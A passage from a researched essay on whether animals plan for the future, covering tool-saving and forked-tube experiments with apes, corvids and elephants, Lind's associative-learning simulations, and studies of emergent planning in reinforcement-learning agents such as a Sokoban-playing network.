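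Small samples also exaggerate published effects. With eight birds, a result is significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.84. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant result will overstate it by at least two-thirds. When journals prefer positive results, readers see mostly these overstatements, and a later team that uses them to choose its sample size will test too few animals.

In their 2021 Eurasian jay study, Benjamin Farrar and his colleagues call for repeats of both their own experiments and the breakfast experiment. They also recommend designs in which each hypothesis predicts a large effect or each bird takes the test several times, since either would make a small sample more informative.

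The Eurasian jay experiments had low statistical power. They used the nine birds in the one colony available at the time, and six reached the test in each experiment. In the first, Quito stored nothing, Wellington stored one nut and Caracas stored 28, all of the same kind. Amodio and colleagues conclude that their results rule out very large effects of planning or compensation, but not smaller ones. Low power is a less convincing explanation for the Canada jays' results because they leaned the other way, though a real difference between species could explain that.

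A later study replicated Clayton and Dickinson's memory results in scrub-jays. However, *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* notes that later work did not replicate some of the evidence that Eurasian jays use flexible strategies to protect their stores.

Reviews differ in how much of this they report. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the scrub-jay result did not replicate in Canada jays. Zentall treats the scrub-jay result as inconsistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis and cites neither the Canada jay result nor the 2021 experiments. The 2007 result is probably best read as suggestive and not yet known to be reliable, even in scrub-jays.

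### From one night to a winter

Even if the breakfast result is sound, the delay was only one night. Scrub-jays may not represent the length of a delay at all when they store food, so a bird that can provide for tomorrow may not be able to provide for a need months away.

In a study of temporal preferences, scrub-jays could store food in trays that they would get back after 1, 25 or 49 hours. The birds used all three about equally. In a second experiment, with delays as short as 7 minutes, they still did not favour the tray that would come back sooner. They may have been indifferent to the delays or unaware of them. The same species can distinguish food it hid 4 hours ago from food it hid 124 hours ago, so an animal that can judge how long ago something happened may not be able to judge how far off a future event is.

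Learning from recovering stored food is also less useful over a winter than in a laboratory. A captive jay can store food, retrieve it and adjust within days. A wild bird that stores in autumn and eats in late winter can learn this way only once a year, and by the time it finds that it stored too little, it may be starving. Inherited tendencies probably influence storing for a season more than storing overnight, which fits what field studies suggest.

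A bird that stores food may or may not be good at waiting or preparing in general. Stevens, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) note in *The domain specificity of intertemporal choice in pinyon jays* that food-storing animals sometimes wait months before retrieving what they hid, but that it is unclear whether this patience extends to other choices.

That uncertainty limits what we can infer about AI from food-storing birds, because their ability to prepare for months ahead may apply only to food and hiding places. An animal that can plan more generally should also be able to prepare for a future problem its species did not evolve to solve, for example by keeping a tool it has only just learned to use.

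## Experiments on saving tools and preparing for two outcomes

### The spoon test

In 2005 the psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the idea of episodic memory, proposed a test of this kind based on an Estonian folktale. A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she didn't bring a spoon. The next night she goes to bed holding one. There is no pudding in her bedroom to prompt her and the spoon is useless there, so she seems to be acting on what she expects to happen later and somewhere else.

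In a spoon test, which requires no language, an animal learns about a problem that it can solve only with a particular tool. Later, and ideally in another place, it can choose from several objects before it gets access to the problem. It passes if it takes the right tool and brings it to the problem.

The basic design of tool-saving experiments goes back to Wolfgang Köhler. In the 1920s he saw chimpanzees prepare for rewards that were in view, and thought that preparing for a reward out of sight would be a bigger achievement. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) describes the experiment he suggested, with the reward in one room, the means of getting it in another, and access to the two rooms at different times.

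### Apes and ravens that kept a useful object

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call ran the first well-known tool-saving experiment with great apes, reported in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus and let each ape handle suitable and unsuitable objects before sending it to a waiting room. They removed whatever it left behind and let it back in an hour later. To get the fruit, the ape had to carry a suitable tool out and remember to bring it back.

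One in four objects was useful, so Lind puts the chance of picking the right one by luck at 25%. The apes did better than this. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, an orangutan called Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 trials. With an overnight delay of 14 hours, Dokana still succeeded more than half the time, and a bonobo called Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, where luck alone would give about 3.

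A further experiment tested whether the apes had taken the tool because they were hungry for fruit at that moment. Two bonobos and two orangutans could use a hook to reach juice instead, and they could not see the apparatus when they chose. They passed again, which makes present hunger a less likely explanation. But an ape that always likes juice has a reason to want the hook now, so the result does not clearly refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

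Mulcahy and Call also tested whether the apes had merely linked the tool with food. They gave other apes the same choice of tools but no apparatus to use them on, and rewarded them for bringing back the right tool. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of the four never brought it and the other two seldom did. A direct link between tool and food should have been enough for this task, so the result counts against that explanation. The apes in the original test could still have linked the tool to the apparatus and the apparatus to food, because removing the apparatus would break that chain too.

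Later experiments offered apes an immediate food reward as an alternative to the tool. Mathias Osvath and Helena Osvath found in 2008 that chimpanzees and orangutans would pass over a small helping of a favourite food for a tool that would get them a larger helping later. Monkeys have done worse, with long-tailed macaques failing to carry a tool away for later use unless the experimenters had trained them extensively to do so.

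Ravens are a useful comparison because they store food but do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) tested five hand-raised ravens, four on each of two tasks. In one, the birds learned to drop a stone into a box to release food. In the other, they learned to give a person a bottle-cap token in exchange for food.

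The tool task went as follows.

1. The raven had five trials in which to learn that the stone opened the box, and could then find out that three other objects did not.
2. The next day it met the box with food inside and no stone within reach. The experimenters then took the box away while it watched.
3. An hour later, in a different place, it could take one object from a tray holding the stone and the other three.
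4. After another 15 minutes the box came back.

The ravens chose the stone and used it in an average of 11 trials out of 14. In the token task they took the token 143 times out of 144 and later exchanged about 78% of those tokens. In her ninth trial, one raven, called None, worked out how to open the box without a tool, so she took no further part in the stone tests.

The results were, if anything, better with a 17-hour delay. Three ravens kept and used the stone in 89% of trials, and four kept and exchanged the token in 96%, though each bird had only six trials per task. The birds had also had more practice by then, so these figures do not show that waiting overnight is easier.

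Kabadayi and Osvath rely most on two other results. All the ravens picked the useful object on their first trial in each task, before they could have learned that choosing it there would bring a reward later. They also seemed to take the delay before the reward into account. When the tray included a small piece of food and the wait was 15 minutes, the ravens chose the stone or the token about 73% of the time and otherwise took the food. When the box or the bartering partner was close by and available immediately, they chose the stone or token every time.

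The first-trial result is good evidence that the birds had not formed a habit of choosing from the tray. The difference between 73% and 100% is harder to interpret. Lind notes that the short-delay test came last, after the ravens had earned many more rewards with the same two objects. They had also just walked past the box or the person, which could have reminded them of the food.

### An object that has always paid

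In both the ape and the raven studies, the right object was also the one the animal had most often used to get food. An animal could therefore pass the test by valuing that object for itself. A raven could take and keep a stone because stones had been good to have, then use it as it had learned to when the box reappeared. It would not need to represent the box's return beforehand.

A longer delay does little to rule this out, because an object that is valuable in the evening is still valuable in the morning. An overnight delay shows that the animal does not lose interest in the object or forget how to use it. The ravens also had a chance to learn that the other three objects were useless, which would have made the stone stand out more. This was one of several published objections to the raven study. Lind later produced similar choices in computer simulations of associative learning.

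A 2008 result from Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck does not fit the idea that only a history of reward matters, which predicts that animals will collect any object that has earned them enough food. They trained chimpanzees heavily to exchange an item for food, checked that the animals understood its use, and then gave them a chance to collect it an hour before the exchange. The chimpanzees failed this test, though they passed a tool test modelled on Mulcahy and Call's. Suddendorf and Corballis took the failure as a sign that great apes have surprisingly poor foresight.

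Osvath and Persson repeated the exchange task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at Furuvik Zoo, where Santino had stockpiled his stones. Before training, none of the apes preferred the bent metal strip to the other objects. They then learned, in 5 to 14 trials, to exchange the strip for a piece of banana. In the main tests, they had to get the strip 15 minutes before anyone asked for it, in a place out of sight of the exchange.

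In the first test, a person held out a tray with four objects, and the ape could take one. Manda, a chimpanzee, took the strip and later exchanged it in 9 of 13 trials. Naong, a male orangutan, did so in 11 of 13. Dunja, a female orangutan, picked the strip in 11 of 14 trials but never exchanged it, because each time she went to join Naong and he took it from her.

The person with the tray might have reminded the apes of bartering, so in the second test the objects lay on the floor of an empty room. Manda brought the strip out in all 12 of her trials but exchanged it in only 6. The other chimpanzee, Maria-Magdalena, brought it out in 7 of 12 trials, which is not clearly better than chance, and exchanged it each time. Dunja would not enter the room, but Naong entered in 8 trials, brought the strip out in 7 of them, and exchanged it each time.

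These results show that chimpanzees and orangutans can defer an exchange, and Osvath and Persson conclude that the 2008 failure is no longer evidence of poor foresight. However, they do not conclude that their own apes were planning. The apes may have picked up the strip because it had often earned them banana, and handed it over later because they remembered having it and a person was asking for it. In that case, they would not have picked it up in order to exchange it later.

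They argue that reward history can't be the whole explanation, since Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had plenty of it and still failed. An ape may also have to learn that people are reliable trading partners. Furuvik's keepers regularly trade food for objects that the apes should not have, and Dunja, who did worst, had lived there for only a year. The suggestion is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison between two small groups of apes with different histories. It also leaves open the possibility that the apes succeeded by learning something broader than a link between one object and food.

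An experiment with children gives more direct evidence that reward history can lead a subject to pass a planning test. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* describes this experiment, which Dickerson, Ainge and Seed published in 2018. Children saw a particular problem and were later offered two objects they valued, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, even though they clearly remembered which problem they had seen. When the useful object is the only valuable one, a child who is not thinking about the problem will still tend to pick it. The same could be true of the apes and ravens.

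### Crows with several valuable tools

The obvious remedy is to make several tools valuable and change which one is needed. The 2020 New Caledonian crow study, with Markus Boeckle as lead author, did this. Its team included researchers who had disagreed about earlier results, among them Clayton, who ran the jay experiments, and Suddendorf, who had criticised work of that kind. The team registered the design before running the study.

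The crows learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus. A stick got meat out of a horizontal tube, a stone released it from a collapsing platform, and a hook dropped into a slot made a dispenser deliver it. They then learned the order of events, using only the tube. A crow saw the tube with food in it for a minute, then moved to a compartment where it could not see the tube. Five minutes later it could choose a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that it could go back to the tube.

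On some training trials the tube held apple, which the crows like less than meat, and the tray offered meat in place of apple. The best choice was then to eat the meat and ignore the tools. These trials were meant to teach the crows to pay attention to what they had seen instead of always taking a stick.

In the test, the crow saw the platform and the dispenser in alternate trials. It had used both before, but never in this sequence with a delay. Since the stick had earned the most food in training, a crow that took the most rewarded tool would have been wrong every time. A crow choosing at random among the five objects would have been right in 2 trials out of 10.

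Four crows reached the test. Neptune chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, Triton and Uranus in 7 each, and Saturn in 3. Five others had dropped out, three because they did not learn to use the tools well enough and two because they did not learn the sequence.

The comparison with random choice slightly favours the crows, because none of them chose the apple or the ball and they may have learned to ignore both. Boeckle and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with three options instead of five, and the same three crows still did better than chance. A stricter comparison is with a crow that realises the tube is gone, rules out the stick and guesses between the stone and the hook. It would get at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six, so only Neptune's score is hard to explain this way. But even that crow would be using what it had seen five minutes earlier.

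This experiment rules out the simplest form of the reward explanation, because a fixed ranking of the tools can't produce 9 correct choices when the right tool changes from trial to trial. It doesn't rule out a subtler form. The crows had learned that stones go with the platform and hooks with the dispenser, so remembering the platform might make the stone more attractive to a crow. The crow could then choose correctly without expecting the platform to return.

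Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is unlikely but acknowledge they can't completely exclude it. They suggest a control in which the crow sees the apparatus removed or destroyed before it chooses. A crow that chooses the stone because it expects to use the platform should then take the apple instead, while one whose memory of the platform merely makes stones attractive should still take the stone.

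### Two outcomes, only one of which will happen

A crow that passes this test needs to represent at most one future. Many human plans prepare for several possible futures, such as taking a coat because it might rain. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf published a simple test of whether apes and young children can do this. An experimenter drops a reward into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the reward falls out of one of two openings. Anyone who understands that it could come out of either one, but not both, should put a hand under each.

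*Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* explains why this is a fairly good test. It needs no spoken instructions. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so neither is too unlikely to be worth preparing for, and covering the second opening takes almost no extra effort. The problem is also right in front of the subject, so an inability to imagine another place would not explain failure.

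Four-year-old children covered both openings straight away and kept doing so. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans covered both openings on the first trial. Two chimpanzees and one orangutan did so at least once later, and one of the chimpanzees did so in 34 of 84 trials. Two-year-old children mostly behaved like the apes, covering one opening as if trying to guess where the reward would land.

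To explain this behaviour, the psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed that apes and young children imagine a single outcome and then treat it as a fact. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* calls this the minimal model. It would explain why animals often choose about equally between a container that certainly holds food and one that has a 50% chance of holding it. However, chimpanzees did not behave as the model predicts when food was hidden in one of two containers. They kept access to both while they searched, but only if they had not seen where the food went.

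The apes might also have failed because using both hands at once is awkward for them. To test this, Lambert and Osvath dropped two rewards together through two parallel tubes, so that a chimpanzee could catch both (*Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, 2018). The chimpanzees covered both tubes in only 24.4% of trials, which suggests that the movement is hard for them or doesn't come to mind. But they did so in just 3.4% of trials when a single reward would fall from one tube or the other. Redshaw and Suddendorf argue from this gap that the difficulty is at least partly mental (*Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, 2024).

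Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, tested a different movement. Sixteen chimpanzees each had a piece of food on each of two tilting platforms. A falling stone could tip a platform and send its food sliding to a human competitor, unless the chimpanzee held the platform steady. In one condition, a straight tube pointed at one platform, so only that food was in danger. In the other, a forked tube pointed at both.

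The chimpanzees held both platforms in 72% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the straight one. Engelmann and colleagues took the difference as evidence that chimpanzees prepare for alternative possibilities. Redshaw and Suddendorf reply that holding both platforms can't show much about reasoning if chimpanzees do it half the time for no good reason. They add that the animals may simply have wanted both the left piece and the right piece, and paid more attention to both when a tube pointed at each. In the forked tube there is only one reward, so this explanation does not apply. On the very first trial, 8 of the 16 chimpanzees held both platforms under the forked tube and 7 did under the straight one, so most of the difference must have appeared later, when experience could have affected their choices.

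The newest chimpanzee study, *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026), makes the 2016 failures look less like a limit of the species. The researchers tested 21 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with an upside-down U-shaped tube, where food could fall from either end. The chimpanzees had been trained to catch food from a straight tube with one hand and had watched six pieces fall from the U-shaped one. In the first 18 trials, which each animal did alone, 11 chimpanzees covered both ends at least once. Four did so in at least half of their trials, and one in all 18.

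Warren and colleagues expected pairs to do better than individuals by taking one end each, but partners did this in only 12 of 684 paired trials. Individual chimpanzees did start using both hands more often when a partner was in the room, and they continued to do so when later tested alone. The researchers attributed this to competition because they found no significant effect of practice.

According to Hope and colleagues, four of these chimpanzees covered both ends on their first trial, which trial and error can't explain. But a chimpanzee could do this by putting a hand wherever there is a hole, or by thinking "maybe left" and "maybe right" without understanding that one excludes the other. Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that similar explanations could apply to some of the children who pass. It is easier to show with the tube test that an animal covers both outcomes than to show how it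 thinks about them.

Asian elephants did worse, though the test suited them less. Hope and colleagues gave 12 elephants in Thailand about 180 solo trials each, and as many in pairs. Eight covered both openings at least once, but only one, a 16-year-old female called Nammei, did so regularly. She first did it after 205 trials. From then on, she covered both openings in 89 of her 192 solo trials. She got the food in 61.5% of the 192, compared with the 50% she could expect from covering one opening.

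An elephant has only one trunk, so Nammei had to put the tip under one opening and curl the rest under the other. She often curled her trunk like this anyway, and she caught less than half of the pieces that landed in the curl. The reward was a small piece of apple, which may not be worth much effort to an animal that eats up to 250 kilograms a day. Hope and colleagues think Nammei probably learned by trial and error. The other elephants switched sides less as the trials went on, which could mean that they had stopped trying to predict the food, or that they had settled on the side they thought gave more food.

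### Why alternatives matter for long plans

An animal that imagines only one future can still get a long way if it can correct its mistakes as they happen. A squirrel that finds a burial site empty can dig somewhere else. But the more steps a plan has, the less likely it is that everything goes as expected. If each of 20 steps independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance for the whole plan is

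0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so about seven plans in eight will meet at least one surprise.

Correcting course afterwards works only if there is still time. In the tube test there isn't, because the hand has to be in place before the food falls. Long projects contain many choices of this kind. Someone setting out on a two-week walk has to decide at home whether to carry a rope in case a river is in flood, because discovering the flood on day nine is too late. Nobody can prepare for every combination of outcomes, since 20 steps with two possible outcomes each produce more than a million combinations. A planner therefore has to work out which surprises it couldn't recover from later, and that requires thinking about outcomes that probably won't happen.

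Evolution can protect an animal against dangers its ancestors met often, for example by making a bird spread its food over many hiding places. To prepare for a new kind of problem, the animal would have to recognise for itself that two things are possible and that only one will happen. Recognising this is a simple form of abstract reasoning, because the same relation holds for tubes, rivers and weather.

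The longest delay in any of these experiments was 17 hours. For the tool and exchange tasks, the delay is the time between choosing the object and using it. The table shows what each experiment found and the explanation it does not rule out.

| Species and task | Delay | Number tested | Result | Surviving rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobos and orangutans, saving a tool | 1 hour; 14 hours | 10 in the 1-hour test | Above chance; best scores 15 of 16 at 1 hour and 8 of 12 at 14 hours | The right tool was the one that had earned food |
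| Ravens, saving a stone or token | 15 minutes; 17 hours | 5, with up to 4 per task | Stone kept and used in 79% of trials, then 89%; token exchanged 78% of the time, then 96% | The stone and token were the objects that had earned food |
| Chimpanzees and orangutans, deferred exchange | 15 minutes | 4 | Three of the four exchanged the strip in at least one test more often than chance predicts | Picking up the strip and handing it over were separately learned acts |
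| New Caledonian crows, choosing among tools | 10 minutes | 4 | 9, 7, 7 and 3 correct out of 10 | Remembering the apparatus made its tool more attractive |
| Chimpanzees and orangutans, forked tube | Seconds | 8 | None covered both openings on the first trial | Using two hands was awkward |
| Chimpanzees, two platforms | Seconds | 16 | Held both in 72% of uncertain trials and 49% of certain ones | They wanted both pieces of food and attended to both |
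| Chimpanzees, U-shaped tube | 5 seconds | 21 | 11 covered both ends at least once when first tested alone | They put a hand under each hole without seeing that one outcome excludes the other |
| Asian elephants, forked tube | About 5 seconds | 12 | One covered both openings regularly, after 205 trials | She learned by trial and error; the others may have found it too awkward |

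## Computer models of planning behaviour

Several rival explanations for tool saving rest on the claim that an animal picks an object because using that object has brought it food before. Stated only in words, the claim is hard to test because it doesn't specify how much training is enough or whether the object's value should last overnight. The ethologist Johan Lind turned it into a computer model and put simulated animals through the procedures of two studies, Mulcahy and Call's with apes and Kabadayi and Osvath's with ravens.

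### Lind's learning model

In Lind's model, a simulated animal meets one stimulus at a time, such as a tool or an apparatus, and responds with an act that brings it to the next stimulus. It has two kinds of memory. The value v estimates how good it is to respond to a particular stimulus with a particular act, and the value w estimates how good it is to face a particular stimulus. Every stimulus also has an inborn value u, which learning cannot change. For example, u is high for food and zero for a stone.

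Suppose the animal faces stimulus S, performs act B and then meets stimulus S′. Both memories move part of the way towards the total value of S′:

Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rate α determines how much the two memories change. The model allows a different rate for each memory, but Lind used the same rate for both. The term w(S′) adds conditioned reinforcement, which means that a stimulus with no inborn value can reward the act that led to it once the stimulus has acquired a learned value.

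The animal then chooses among the available acts with probability

P(B) = exp[β × v(S→B)] / Σ exp[β × v(S→B′)]

where the sum runs over all the acts B′ that it could perform. If β is zero, it chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the act with the highest v.

Take an animal that is learning to use a tool on an apparatus. Let the learning rate be 0.5, let food be worth 8, and let all learned values start at zero. Each time the animal uses the tool and gets food, the apparatus's learned value moves halfway towards 8:

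- first trial: 0 + 0.5 × (8 − 0) = 4
- second trial: 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 6
- third trial: 6 + 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 7

Now the animal picks up the tool and encounters the apparatus. It has not received any food yet, but the apparatus is worth 7, so the value of taking the tool rises from 0 to 3.5. If the animal next has to choose between the tool and three useless objects whose values are still zero, and β is 1, it will take the tool about 92% of the time, up from 25% before training.

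Without w, the model's term for conditioned reinforcement, the apparatus has no value when the animal reaches it, so taking the tool never gains any value. Lind ran this simpler version, and it could not reproduce either study. It did not get better at choosing the right object, and when a small piece of food was on offer, it increasingly took the food. The simplest kind of associative learning therefore does not explain these results, but a version with conditioned reinforcement might.

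The full model also accounts for the ravens' success on their first trials, which Kabadayi and Osvath treated as evidence against habit. Training had already made the stone and the token valuable before the birds saw them on a tray.

### What a longer delay adds

Lind represented each minute of delay by one time step, during which the simulated animal met only a background stimulus. The values of the tool and of taking it are long-term memories that do not fade during the delay, so the animal has the same reason to take the tool whether the delay is 1 hour or 14. If the model is right, an ape that passes the test after a 14-hour delay has shown no more foresight than one that passes after 1 hour.

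The model simulates choosing an object and using it, and assumes that the animals can hold things and find their way between rooms. That assumption is reasonable, but the model leaves out whether an animal holds on to the object during the delay.

Kabadayi and Osvath report that in six of the eight first trials, the ravens chose the right object and used it after the delay. They kept it by hiding it, which they had not done with these objects before. The hiding could still be a simple response, since ravens habitually hide food and may treat other valuable things the same way, but the simulation does not show that it is.

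### How well the simulations fit

Lind simulated 500 animals in each experiment, with a learning rate of 0.2 and a β of 1. Food had a value of 6, except for the small immediate reward, which had a value of 2. The same settings had to fit both studies.

Lind's simulations reproduced the broad pattern of results from the ape and raven experiments. The simulated apes improved while the tube was the right tool and got worse when the experiment switched to the hook, as the real apes did. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, which Lind attributes to their having more training and a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. The simulated ravens chose the right object less often when they could have a small piece of food at once, and almost always chose it in the final test, where they could use it immediately.

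That last difference matters because Kabadayi and Osvath had argued that a bird that merely valued the stone would choose it equally often whatever the delay. Lind's account explains the difference without assuming that the birds think about the delay. With a delay, choosing the object led to a reward only every second time, because the bird chose it once before the wait and again afterwards, whereas without a delay every choice could lead straight to food.

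The model fitted less well in three places. It underestimated how often the ravens would choose the stone. They took it in 50 of 56 trials in the first test, although by Lind's count they needed as few as eight training trials with it, compared with 35 for the token. Lind suggests that these hand-raised birds, used to people, objects and experiments, started with knowledge that the simulated ones lacked. That is plausible, but prior knowledge could explain almost any case in which the birds did better than the model.

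The model also underestimated how often ravens would choose a small immediate food reward over the token. Its simulated ravens almost never did, whereas real ravens did in 15 of 56 trials. So the birds were more sensitive to delay than the model can explain. This sensitivity need not involve foresight, since a bird might value an object less if it has usually had to wait for the reward.

The simulation fit worst with the experiment in which Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out conditioning by rewarding apes for bringing back the right tool without letting them use it. Lind reports that the apes made 2 correct returns out of 16, fewer than in the simulation. He suggests that the link between tool and reward was unclear to them, and notes that raising the model's cost for bringing back the tool would improve the fit. But this would change a setting after seeing the result, and the simulation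 would also have to fit the other experiments with the new setting.

Lind concludes that one cannot rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of both studies. Stockholm University's press release, *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, goes further and presents the work as rejecting human-like planning in these animals. The simulations don't support that claim, because Lind compared the data with two learning models but not with a planning model, which might have fitted just as well.

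His model also has limits that he acknowledges. It doesn't include changes in motivation, such as hunger for one food but not another, so it doesn't apply to the jay experiments. As it stands, it also couldn't pass the test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, because a simulated crow would always choose the stick, the tool that had brought it the most food. Counting the memory of the apparatus as part of the stimulus would help, but the crow would then have to hold that memory for five minutes. Lind distinguishes such short-term memory from the lasting kind that his model relies on.

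### Critics and defenders of the raven study

Lind presents his results as support for critics who had already explained the ravens' behaviour by associative learning. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf published one such critique in 2017. Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?* reports Taylor and Redshaw's objection that the birds might have learned to associate the tool with excellent food. Experiments with apes had controlled for this by offering a second tool, which has the same pleasant associations as the first but is of no extra use to an animal that already has one. The raven study had no such control.

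The psychologist Robert Hampton was blunter, writing in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (2019) that the study does not demonstrate planning in ravens. He asked for experiments that explicitly test alternative explanations, and for interpretations without "unjustified anthropomorphic embellishment".

Others thought the original experiments had already answered the simplest version of the objection. Alice Auersperg, who studies animal cognition in Vienna, told Gizmodo that the birds' willingness to give up immediate food showed that they weren't just picking the one object they associated with food. The immediate reward was itself food, and the ravens took it every time in control trials with no tool or token on the tray. But Lind's model can reproduce this self-control, because an object that has often led to a large reward can become more valuable than a small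 immediate reward.

Osvath and Kabadayi defended the conclusion of their raven study in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that one cannot currently sense, in areas of behaviour for which one has no predisposition. Lind replies that his simulated animals meet this definition. They take a stone when no food is in sight because of what they learned in training, yet they can't imagine an outcome or compare two possible futures.

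The two sides therefore disagree partly about what planning is. If it means choosing well for a future the animal cannot yet perceive, Lind's simulated ravens plan, and real ones very probably do too. If it requires representing that future, the simulated ravens do not plan, and the experiments do not show whether real ones do. The second definition is the useful one for predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, because an animal that can work out consequences should cope better there than one that relies on values it has already learned.

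The argument continued in a debate about whether animals and people have two separate systems for dealing with time. Osvath and Kabadayi (2019), in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time*, doubted that there are two and complained that the theory's proponents had misdescribed the raven results.

### Foraging agents without a built-in planner

Lind finds it odd that AI researchers credit associative learning with beating people at Go and chess, while many animal researchers consider it too weak to explain the behaviour of ravens. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Go and chess programs he cites also searched through possible future moves. Model-free agents provide better evidence. They learn from reward which actions to take, and are built without a planner or a separate component for predicting what will happen next.

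Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents of this kind in a simulated environment called ForageWorld. Each arena is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 area around it. It eats cows, drinks from lakes and avoids predators. The cows live in patches that run out and refill. The agent earns reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. It is a recurrent neural network, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next and can use it as memory.

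In a new arena, trained ForageWorld agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, then mostly went straight back to patches they had found. An analysis of which patch an agent was heading for 50 steps before it ate there found that agents favoured patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators, and patches they had visited recently. Janmaat looked for this sort of behaviour in wild chimpanzees as a sign of something more than habit. The ForageWorld agents show that training by reward can produce a general way of weighing several conditions that also works in places they have never been.

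To look for planning, the researchers recorded the network's internal state and the agent's position at every step. They then fitted a decoder, a simple statistical formula for predicting the agent's position some number of steps later from the internal state alone. They fitted it to the first three-quarters of each episode and tested it on the rest. The decoder beat chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps ahead and about as far into the past. The agents ate about once every 95 steps, so this is roughly the time between meals.

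Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the planning as emerging without explicit world models or memory modules. That is true, but the agents did not learn from reward alone. They were also trained to report their current position relative to where they started. When the researchers removed this extra training, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The extra training concerned the agent's present position, so it did not teach planning directly, but without it the agents did not develop the signal that the researchers cite as evidence of planning.

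The signal could also have another cause. If an agent is running straight towards a lake, its current position and heading predict well where it will be in 50 steps, even if nothing in the network represents the lake. The orangutans' calls raised the same problem. In a 2026 article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan accept that behaviour alone hardly distinguishes planning from deciding moment by moment or following a simple rule. They regard the decoded positions as strong evidence of planning, but suggest that planning may not be binary.

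*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared two model-free agents with one that learned to predict its environment and could imagine 15 steps ahead. Each agent had to decide when to leave a patch of food that was running out. In theory, a forager should leave when its rate of gain falls to the average it could get by moving on. The predictive agent came closest to this rule, and Fonseca and colleagues credit its ability to anticipate. But the three agents used different learning methods, so prediction may not be the only reason it did better.

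### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence that training by reward can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a move that looks best at the moment can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a model-free recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. The network solved more puzzles when it had to wait a few steps before its first move, and the benefit levelled off at about six steps. In puzzles that it could solve only with this extra time, the wait made it slower to place the first three boxes but faster to place the fourth, possibly because it made fewer early placements that caused problems later. Without the extra time, it sometimes walked in circles. About 82% of these circles disappeared when the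 network was first given as many steps to compute as the circle had taken, which suggests that it used the pacing to gain computing time.

This looks like thinking ahead, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not establish what was happening inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of the same type. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They looked for these abilities in three steps.

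1. They searched for a plan. For each square of the board, they trained a simple decoder to read from the network's internal state whether a box would later be pushed off that square, and in which direction. Another decoder did the same for the player's own movements. Both did far better than decoders that saw only the board, so the network had already worked out much of what it was going to do.
2. They watched the plan develop. Drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded moves formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles the network started with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it wait for five steps, the decoded plan became a better match for what the network eventually did.
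3. They changed the plan. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, they altered the internal state so that it marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the start of the long one. They then checked whether the network solved the puzzle by the long route.

In the third step, which the ForageWorld study lacks, the researchers altered the network's layers. Changes concerning the player's own route made the network take the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of the three layers was altered, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The altered signals therefore influenced the network's decisions and did not merely accompany them.

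The evidence for evaluation is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples where the network seems to reject a bad route. The network's design also suits the game, since its internal state is laid out like the board and it performs several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in some other networks, including one that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment. The plans they found cover one small, fully visible puzzle, which is far from pursuing an outcome for weeks.

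### Separating planning from learned values

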